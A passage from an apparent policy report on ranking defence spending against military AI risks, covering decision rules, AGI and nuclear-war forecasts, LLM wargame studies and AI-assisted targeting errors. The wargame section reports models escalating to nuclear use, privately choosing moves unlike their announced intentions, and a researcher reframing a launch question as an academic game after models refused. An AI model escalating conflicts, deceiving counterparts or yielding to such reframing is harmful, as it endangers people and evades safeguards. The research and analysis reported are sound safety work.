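| None | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.0 | 14% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 6.2 | 30% |
| 20% | 7.6 | 11.6 | 67% |

A government that maximises expected utility spends 6.4 per cent of output on defence, mostly on high technology. If it wants a plan that can tolerate errors of 67 per cent, it spends three times as much, and most of the increase goes to traditional forces. The acceptable loss is the most the government would lose within the tolerated range of error. If its estimates were right, the most expensive plan in the table would cost only about 5 per cent of consumption.

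The two approaches differ much less when the budget is fixed. With 20 per cent of output to spend, a government that maximises expected utility puts 9.2 per cent of output into high technology and 10.8 per cent into traditional forces, while one that maximises robustness puts in 7.8 per cent and 12.2 per cent. The robust plan's expected cost is higher by only about 0.1 per cent of consumption. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much to spend on defence in total, and a ministry with a fixed budget may lose very little by choosing the robust plan.

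All these figures are for a hypothetical country, and the shift towards traditional forces follows from the assumption that they are better at preventing extreme damage. An analyst who thought tanks were now more likely to fail catastrophically, because cheap drones can destroy them, would get the opposite result from the same method.

Ben-Gad and colleagues support their assumption with two historical cases. During the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers captured a bridge over the Euphrates. The information network that was supposed to warn it of enemy movements indicated that one Iraqi brigade was coming, but three arrived. Heavy armour, which the army had been planning to phase out, saved the battalion. The case illustrates how a force can come to depend on a network that fails.

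The other case is less convincing. France spent between half and one per cent of its output each year from 1930 to 1935 on the Maginot line, a chain of forts along its border. Most of the forts worked as intended in 1940, but the German army went round them through the Ardennes. Ben-Gad and colleagues compare the line to high-technology spending, because it promised few casualties and failed catastrophically. But France paired the line with a large conscript army, and the main alternative was a small professional force trained in new methods of manoeuvre. Before the war it was much harder to tell which plan was fragile, and an analyst in 1930 might well have classed the line as the traditional option.

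### Comparisons on real problems

The ministry's example shows only that the rules can disagree, because its losses were invented to make them do so. Studies of real decisions are needed to find out how often the rules disagree in practice, and most such studies concern water and climate.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple computer model of a town that pollutes a lake. Above some unknown level of pollution, the lake becomes choked with algae, possibly for good. They compared expected utility, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, performing acceptably across many futures, and keeping options open. Similar strategies were the most robust under all three versions. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be better than the optimal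 one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

A ministry with only two measures to choose from, both specialised, may have no robust option. In the invented example, removing incident response would leave every remaining measure with a regret of at least 40.

*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, a later study of the same kind of lake, gives a stronger reason to look beyond expected utility. The study identified the strategy with the highest expected utility, then tested it under deep uncertainty, where it performed much worse. This is a real drawback of relying on one set of probabilities, though the lake model was simplified and the result depends on how far the tests departed from the original assumptions.

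*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012) is the closest comparison of two robustness-based methods, and was written by researchers from both sides. Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap and Robust Decision Making, RAND's procedure for stress-testing strategies, to the same choice of paths for greenhouse gas emissions. The recommendations were similar but not identical. The methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise probabilities. Sniedovich, who reviewed a draft, pointed out that the analysts had only four strategies and 2,662 possible cases to consider. He thought they could easily have tested every strategy in every case instead of working outwards from an estimate, which seems right for a problem that small.

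McPhail and colleagues tried to explain when rules agree. They applied ten rules to three problems: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. For each pair of rules, they counted how many pairs of plans both rules put in the same order. The figures below are percentages of all pairs of plans.

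| Rules compared | Adelaide water supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Waas flood damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Equal weights and worst case | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and worst case | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |

In most of these problems, the familiar rules agreed at least nine times out of ten. The exception was Adelaide, where many plans did not meet demand in any year of their worst scenarios. The worst-case rule therefore ranked those plans as equal, while the other two rules could still separate them by their performance in other scenarios.

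Rules are more likely to agree when they are similar and when one plan is consistently better than another. Rules that averaged the outcomes or picked out a single one usually agreed with one another, but a rule based on how sharply peaked the outcomes were put plans in the same order as equal weights in only 9 to 47 per cent of cases. If one plan beats another in every scenario, then equal weights, the worst-case rule and minimax regret will all rank it at least as high. These three rules can put two plans in opposite orders only when each plan is better in some scenarios and worse in others.

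Measures against military AI risks probably fall into this second group more often than flood defences do. Higher dikes help in most futures in which the river rises, whereas a crisis channel does nothing about a home-made pathogen, nor does DNA screening help with a false missile warning. Rapid AGI may also resemble the worst scenarios in Adelaide, in which almost every plan does badly. A ministry should therefore expect more disagreement than most of the water studies found, at least when it compares specialised measures.

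McPhail and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons, several of which found that the choice of rule could greatly affect the result. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, tried five definitions of robustness on European energy policy and found that each emphasised a different aspect of what makes a policy robust. They recommend using several, and reporting a policy's average performance separately from how much it varies. Filling in a table of losses is difficult and expensive, but once a ministry has one, applying four more rules takes only a few minutes.

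### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, a team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce published the first results of a similar exercise for AI emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows an approach that defence and homeland security planners already use. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many scenarios, then build up the abilities needed most often, instead of ranking threats.

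The team collected about 28 scenarios of four types: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. To avoid collecting many versions of the same scenario, it chose three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. It then listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as shutting down AI systems already in use.

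Raters judged each capability against each scenario. They first asked whether it was relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Five rules turned these ratings into priorities, and a capability's score under each rule was the share of scenarios in which it met the conditions:

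| Rule | What a capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Be at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Have a major effect on the outcome, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Be at least partly effective, at no more than financial and operational cost |
| Load-bearing | Be at least partly effective, with no realistic substitute |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens human existence |

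"No-regret" has its everyday meaning here. The rule is unrelated to minimax regret because it does not compare a capability with the best available alternative. All five rules are forms of satisficing because they count the scenarios in which a capability is good enough.

Most of the rules produced a similar order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top of nearly every list. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which put containing AI systems already in use at the top. Containment met that rule's conditions in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met them in only 4 per cent. Coordination helped in many crises, but only a little.

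Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern survives a full study, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. However, the pilot is weak evidence for the pattern, because members of the team did the rating and had covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They say they do not hold strongly to the ranking.

The main problem is that the rules share most of their conditions, so some agreement between their rankings is built in. More raters would not change that. Suppose one capability is at least partly effective in 20 of 28 scenarios and another in only 6. Every rule in the table starts from those scenarios and removes some of them. The second capability can never score above 6, and the first stays ahead unless the extra conditions remove at least 14 of its 20 scenarios. The order changed most under the decisive-only rule, which is unsurprising because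 it is the only rule that raises the standard for effectiveness.

The rules also leave out probabilities and costs, which are most of what divides the two schools. Without probabilities, the pilot cannot show whether an expected-loss ranking would agree with the others. A cheap capability can get the same score as a very expensive one because the rules ignore costs. In the ministry's example, the rules that disagreed most sharply used different information, and the pilot did not test any such pair.

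The choice of scenarios matters too, because each one counts equally. Mengesha and colleagues cite a US example as a warning. Of the 15 official planning scenarios used to draw up a national list of capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities against terrorism. Their own method makes such a bias easier to see, because they state in advance which features should vary across the scenarios, but a different team would have chosen different features.

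Some of the pilot's advice makes sense even if its ranking is wrong. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments decide now which institution would lead in each type of AI crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little compared with building a new capability, and they would be hard to take during an emergency.

Priority lists of any kind may be of limited use in some loss-of-control scenarios. In these scenarios, the pilot's raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities to be necessary at the same time, with no substitute for any of them. If the raters were right, a government that bought only the top six capabilities on its list would still be unable to respond, whichever rule had produced the list. It would need to pay for all 12 or find another way to reduce the risk.

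## Whether usable probabilities exist for military AI risks

The AI crisis pilot left out probabilities, and people who work on these risks disagree about whether anyone could have supplied them. Supporters of expected-loss ranking think a rough probability, honestly stated, is better than none, since every budget implies one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study of how closely forecasters and specialists agree, starts from the similar premise that forecasting influences policy whether or not decision-makers call it forecasting.

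Sceptics reply that a number without a track record misleads people. A minister who reads "4 per cent" in a briefing will probably treat it as a measurement even if it was a guess, and the adviser's caveats are often lost when somebody copies the figure into a budget paper.

Usable probabilities exist for some military AI risks but not others, so each side is partly right. Even a rough probability is usable if its likely error would not change the decision. The sensor, for example, was the better purchase if the chance of a false-warning crisis exceeded 2 per cent. An estimate of 5 to 50 per cent is enough to justify buying it, but an estimate of 0.5 to 20 per cent does not settle the ministry's choice, because the chance could be above or below 2 per cent.

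A news story about an AI error may show only that such an error is possible. To estimate its probability, an analyst also needs to know how often the same task was done correctly. The analyst needs separate evidence to estimate the impact, because most errors do little harm.

### Dates for AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AGI forecasts for RAND. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review compares two surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart. Both asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and about the full automation of labour.

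| Median estimate for | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years |

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the researchers had good reason to change their minds. But a government that had based a long-term programme on the 2022 figures would have had to rethink it almost at once.

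The gap between the two rows is even more worrying. Machines that beat humans at every task could presumably do every job, yet the 2023 respondents expected full automation to take another 69 years. Employers need time to adopt a technology, but Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took only two to four decades to show productivity gains from electricity. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the 69 years, since a different framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

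Forecasts made in other ways have moved in the same direction. On Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's test for AGI is easier to meet than many definitions. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the case that AGI is closer than people used to believe. That seems fair, though forecasters read one another's work, so their methods are less independent than they look. An older analysis found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The 2023 survey fits that pattern, but the recent Metaculus median was only about seven years away.

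The more basic problem is that no AGI forecasts can yet be scored against outcomes, so a ministry can't tell which forecasters deserve more weight.

Even a reliable forecast of when AGI will arrive would not give the ministry a probability for the rapid AGI scenario in the earlier example with four measures. That scenario requires somebody to build AGI within ten years and before anyone can reliably control it, and surveys about dates help only with the first condition. An adviser who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20 per cent, and the chance of poor control if it arrives at 25 per cent, gets 5 per cent for the scenario. An adviser who puts those chances at 60 and 50 per cent gets 30 per cent. The difference matters because if the optimist in the example raised rapid AGI from 5 to 30 per cent and scaled down the other scenarios in proportion, the measure with the lowest expected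 loss would change from disinformation defence to biosecurity screening.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise around a single date. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They think some of the inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computing power and investment, have real predictive value and can guide action in the near term. They also point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. This is good advice for AGI, where the estimates are so unstable, but some other risks on a ministry's list may be easier to forecast.

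### Nuclear war by 2045

Nuclear war is a better-defined event. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about world events over short periods. The median specialist said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, according to the press release, PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

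If the risk is steady, these figures come to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. On the five-year scale in Britain's National Risk Register, the specialists' estimate would score 3 for likelihood and the superforecasters' would score 2. The fivefold disagreement is large but much smaller than the 200-fold range in the ransomware model, and neither group thinks the risk is negligible.

It is hard to say whether experts or skilled generalists deserve more trust. Sarma and colleagues report that the combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions that resolve soon, and that Metaculus has a good record of calibration. But they doubt that this skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. They cite a tournament on existential risks in which specialists and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI after months of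 structured discussion. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and also covered nuclear weapons and biological risks.

Researchers can test long-range forecasts, but it takes decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues took forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 and analyzed them in 2022 and 2023.

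Waiting until 2045 would not do much to settle the dispute over nuclear war either, because a war probably will not happen and its absence would barely distinguish two low estimates. If none has occurred by then, a forecast of 5 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 1 per cent gets 0.0001, both excellent. Someone who initially finds the two forecasts equally credible should end up only 51 per cent confident in the lower one.

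Neither median isolates the effect of AI. If AI in command systems raised the risk by a tenth, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the specialists' figure and 0.1 to the superforecasters', but the tenth is a guess. The survey also included questions about how particular geopolitical developments and policies would change the risk, according to a Harvard Kennedy School notice about a later article on the survey. Answers to these questions are closer to what a ministry needs, since it must choose between policies. They are also harder to check, because no one can observe what would have happened under the policies it rejected.

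A ministry can still test its choice of measures against the survey's range of 1 to 5 per cent, but it could not use the survey to argue for spending on AI safety in particular.

### Escalation through AI decision support

Researchers can't watch hundreds of real crises, so they put language models in simulated ones. In the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models ran rival states through a 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models picked from 27 set actions, from negotiation to war, and all of them escalated at the start with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that most of the models chose violent or nuclear actions only rarely.

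Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

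The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but signals include alerts and posturing, so this figure is not a rate of nuclear war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and miscommunication. In both games GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions, which the rule raised to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground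 to the opponent, even when losing badly.

These percentages describe how three models behaved in games that Payne designed. They are also imprecise, because each model appeared only 14 times and a single game shifts its percentage by about 7 points. A model that started all-out war in one game out of six would still have about an 8 per cent chance of never doing so in 14 games. Claude's zero is therefore weak evidence that it would never start one.

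The effect of deadlines is more informative because it is large. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A defence ministry could separate them by running the same crisis with and without a deadline, and it would have good reason to do so before giving such a model to officers working under time pressure.

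Payne's models also acted as heads of government, whereas a decision-support system advises people. To apply the game's results to a real crisis, an analyst would need to know how often commanders follow the advice and whether they would have been more cautious without it. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues helps with the second question. According to Payne, it found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

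Small changes to the test can alter the result. Touchent gave nine models the same history of a nine-round conflict between two fictional countries and asked for a decision in the tenth round, varying only the language of the prompt (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, August 2026). According to the summary of this study in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published the same month, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. It also cites earlier work in which rewording a prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed a model's decisions.

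Touchent's game made a nuclear launch unusually attractive because only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the opponent and won the game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game. The strike rates don't show how often a real adviser would recommend a strike, but the comparison between languages is sound evidence that a safety test in English may not cover a system that allies use in another language.

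The new benchmark deals with some of this instability by repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers, and adding different framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. A ministry that tested its own system this way could get a decent estimate of how often it recommends escalation in a given set of cases, and could check whether an update had raised that rate. The simulated crises so far show that models can escalate, and they help identify the conditions that make models escalate more, but they do not give a probability of war.

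### A near miss at sea

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which draws on the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake.

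The account depends on anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. If it is right, it is the best available evidence that AI decision support can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash. The false claim passed every check until shortly before the boarding, probably in part because it came in a standard format that commanders are used to trusting.

Turning the incident into a probability is much harder. One known case in a year is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true average anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. Even that range holds only if there were no other cases, and the public knows about this one only because people talked to reporters.

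Analysts also don't know how many times AI helped with a similar report and got it right, so they lack a denominator for an error rate. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. Dividing one near miss by that number of prompts would give a tiny but nearly meaningless rate, because many of the prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a government system at all.

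The impact is uncertain too. One source said the report "almost started a war". The Chinese crew might equally have let the Americans aboard, been outraged, and left the matter to diplomats. The boarding did not take place, so nobody can observe what would have followed.

### What wartime records leave out

Wars with heavy use of AI ought to produce better data. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US military has used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly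 60 per cent of the time.

That figure is an error rate for a defined task, and analysts can use it to compare systems or to decide how many human reviewers to hire. It does not mean that 40 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, because people review the suggestions, many targets come from lists drawn up years earlier, and mistaking one type of lorry for another may not change whether it is a lawful target.

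The school strike in Minab shows how hard it is to count AI errors. On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school there and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials, though other reports give different figures. Many people suspected AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officials who blame people for failing to keep the target information up to date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later *Los Angeles Times* investigation that supports this. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

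A researcher who counts only errors made by an AI system would exclude Minab, but one who thinks fast AI targeting gave people less time to notice old mistakes might include it. Both definitions are reasonable, and when there are few cases, the choice between them could easily double the error rate.

Older records have the same trouble. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

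| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes, though deaths per strike also rose by about a third. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also declared part of the country an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously needed to meet a standard of near certainty. The figures therefore can't show that AI caused the increase. They are only weak evidence against the claim that AI made the strikes safer, because the policy change could have hidden an improvement.

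To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to know which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that killed two farm workers after Maven detected their vehicle. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from a book. In some cases officials may not know either. Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the US department, when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

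Most of these cases are harms in single engagements, so they are not strategic risks in themselves. They matter here because the same kinds of software inform decisions in a crisis between major powers. Such crises are far rarer than strikes, so if nobody can work out AI's error rate from hundreds of strikes, a handful of crises will not be enough either.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments keep the details of their nuclear warning systems secret, so researchers have even less data for estimating probabilities. Much of the published work consists of arguments about what could happen. One worry is that AI will shorten the time leaders have to decide. Payne also cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether the state carries it out. If so, the same system could make a deliberate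 attack less likely while making an accidental war more likely.

Payne's accident rule gives some information about impact. The two accidents that ended in all-out war happened when GPT-5.2 had already chosen nuclear campaigns or final warnings, which fits the common-sense view that a malfunction does more damage late in a crisis than early. The rule gives no information about how often real systems malfunction, because Payne set the accident rate.

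Engineers can estimate part of that rate by running new warning software alongside the old system for years, without letting it trigger anything, and counting its false alarms. But even if there are none in *n* years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ten years without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of one every three or four years. To show that false alarms happen less than once a century, engineers would need 300 years without one.

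Simulation can supply years of data quickly, but only for conditions that the engineers think to simulate. Running 30 copies of the software for ten years does not help much if all 30 monitor the same sky, because an odd reflection that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the rest. Each major update also makes the old record less useful, because it changes the system somewhat.

The probability that the software misses an attack is even harder to estimate, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to test it on. As in the earlier event tree, the later steps depend on people, and officers who know they are in an exercise may not behave as they would in a crisis.

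### AI-assisted weapons of non-state groups

Analysts can estimate the expected loss from terrorists the same way as from ransomware gangs, by multiplying attempts, chance of success and damage, but they have no steady stream of terrorist attacks to check the estimate against.

With biological weapons, the chance of success is the easiest factor to study. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills, let half of them use AI, and compare the results. Suppose AI tripled the success rate in such a trial, and the same effect in a real attack raised a determined group's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. If between 0.5 and 5 groups try in a decade, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.005–0.05 to 0.015–0.15. The trial has measured the effect of AI quite well, but the expected number of successful attacks is still uncertain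 by a factor of ten, almost entirely because we don't know how many groups will try.

A trial of this kind would also miss people who attempt an attack only because AI makes it look feasible. It could not show how many people a new pathogen would kill, which depends on the disease and on how quickly governments respond. Capability tests therefore give good evidence about one part of the probability and hardly any about impact.

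Expert surveys can fill some of the gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the nuclear survey, has also asked specialists and superforecasters about biological attacks that use AI, and so far the two groups' estimates are fairly close. This agreement makes the estimates easier for a ministry to adopt, but two groups that read the same research can make the same mistake.

The evidence about terrorists using AI-guided weapons is weaker. Hehir warns that capable autonomous weapons could spread widely enough for terrorists to use them in atrocities. The warning is plausible, but it includes no estimate of how many groups would get such weapons or how soon.

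### Quantities a ministry can estimate

Estimates are good when a task is narrow and repeats often, and poor when they depend on rare decisions by a few people.

| Quantity | Can a ministry estimate it now? | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How often software misidentifies familiar objects | Yes | Tests on labelled images |
| How often a model recommends escalation in a fixed scenario | Yes, for that version, prompt and language | Repeated runs |
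| How often staff catch a false AI-assisted report | Yes, roughly | Exercises with planted errors |
| How much AI helps an amateur with a laboratory task | Yes, roughly | Controlled trials |
| Chance of a large nuclear war by 2045 | Only to within a factor of five or more | Surveys of specialists and forecasters |
| How much AI changes that chance | No | Judgement |
| Chance that AGI arrives before anyone can control it | No | Judgement |

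A ministry can combine reliable estimates with less reliable ones, as long as it keeps track of which is which. Suppose, using invented numbers for a case like the Chinese ship, that analysts write 200 AI-assisted reports a year about suspicious cargo, tests show that 2 per cent contain a serious false claim, and exercises show that reviewers miss half of those. Two false reports a year would then get past review. If commanders order a boarding in one case out of ten, there will be a mistaken boarding about once every five years. The chance that a boarding leads to shooting might be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. The expected number of clashes is therefore between one a century and one a decade, and software testing will not narrow that range.

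The early part of the chain is still worth measuring, because a ministry can act on it. If reviewers miss half of the false reports, better checks could prevent many mistaken boardings, whatever the chance that a boarding leads to shooting. Measuring this also takes fairly little work. A ministry that slipped 100 false reports into its exercises could estimate the share its reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points. It could also require staff to record when they use AI in an intelligence report or a strike. Later analysts would then have the number of uses they need to calculate a rate, which is missing from the records of Somalia and Iraq.

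These tests work best on unintended mistakes. A rival that learns how the software fails, or how reviewers check its reports, can try to cause the failure, and the failure rate measured in peacetime exercises may then be much too low.

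## Opponents who respond to what is done

A rival can study how warning software fails and then cause the failure. If it sees a stronger defence, it may go elsewhere, wait, or give up. The probability of an attack by a given route therefore depends on the defence, and an estimate made before the ministry chose its defence may be wrong afterwards. By contrast, raising a town's flood wall does not change the chance of heavy rain, so engineers can estimate that chance once and use it to compare walls of any height.

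Suppose a terrorist group is certain to attack once. Officials think it will use route one with probability 0.8, causing a loss of 50 units, and route two with probability 0.2, causing a loss of 45. The expected loss is 40 + 9 = 49. If the ministry closes route one and the group moves to route two, the loss is 45, so the closure saves 4 units rather than the 40 that route one contributed to the expected loss. If the ministry instead closes route two and the group then always uses route one, the ministry spends money and the expected loss rises by 1 unit, to 50, rather than falling by 9.

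Suppose the same money would buy better emergency care, which cuts the loss by 20 per cent on either route. This saves 9.8 units if the group keeps to its original probabilities and 10 if it always uses route one. Emergency care saves only a quarter as much as closing route one under the officials' fixed probabilities, but more than twice as much against a group that always switches.

Some attackers would give up instead of switching. If *s* is the chance that a group planning to use route one moves to route two when route one closes, closing it saves 40 − 36*s* units. That beats emergency care unless *s* is above about 84 per cent, so the ministry does not need a precise estimate of *s*. Closing route one could also deter attackers who preferred route two, and if every attacker gave up, it would save all 49 units. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's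 Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that analysts who ignore attackers' reactions overstate the value of a defence when attackers can switch, and understate it when the defence would deter them.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security, set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, built much of its risk analysis on one formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

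Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. Their product is the expected loss from one kind of attack. People may first have used the formula in the nineteenth century to forecast flood risks on the Thames. It works well for floods, although even there the factors are not quite independent, because a better levee encourages people to build behind it.

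Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the department's methods, and the council's committee examined six of them. The committee thought it was sensible to break a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Attackers look for targets that are both vulnerable and valuable, so protecting one target changes the threat to the others. An analyst can estimate each factor conditional on the others and still multiply them, but a simple product cannot represent how a choice about one factor affects the others.

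The Federal Emergency Management Agency's grants to states and cities show how far practice could depart from the formula. The agency had too few staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them. A city that improved its defences would have kept the same vulnerability score. In most programmes the agency weighted consequence at 80 per cent and threat at 20 per cent. Consequence depended mainly on population, so applicants were ranked roughly by population.

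A National Research Council committee recommended that the Department of Homeland Security explore models in which the probabilities of an attacker's actions change in response to events. The committee found that none of the department's risk analysis methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate to support the department's decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

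### Ezell and colleagues against Brown and Cox

Ezell and colleagues defended conventional risk analysis in 2010. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the assessor knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a reactor, so the two cases do not differ fundamentally. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating the chance of an attack. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since an analyst who expects attackers to move to route two can give route two a higher probability.

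Brown and Cox (the critic of risk matrices discussed earlier) replied with a series of invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. So whichever attacks the experts rank as most likely will not happen.

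A government could prevent this by keeping its ranking secret, but secrecy does not help with their next example. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. If it learns that both would work, it chooses A. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

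| What the attacker can find out | Protect only against B | Split the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes the attacker knows only what the defender knows will protect only against B, and will be wrong in two of the three cases. If the defender cannot tell which case applies, Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst-case expected loss is smallest, which here means splitting the protection.

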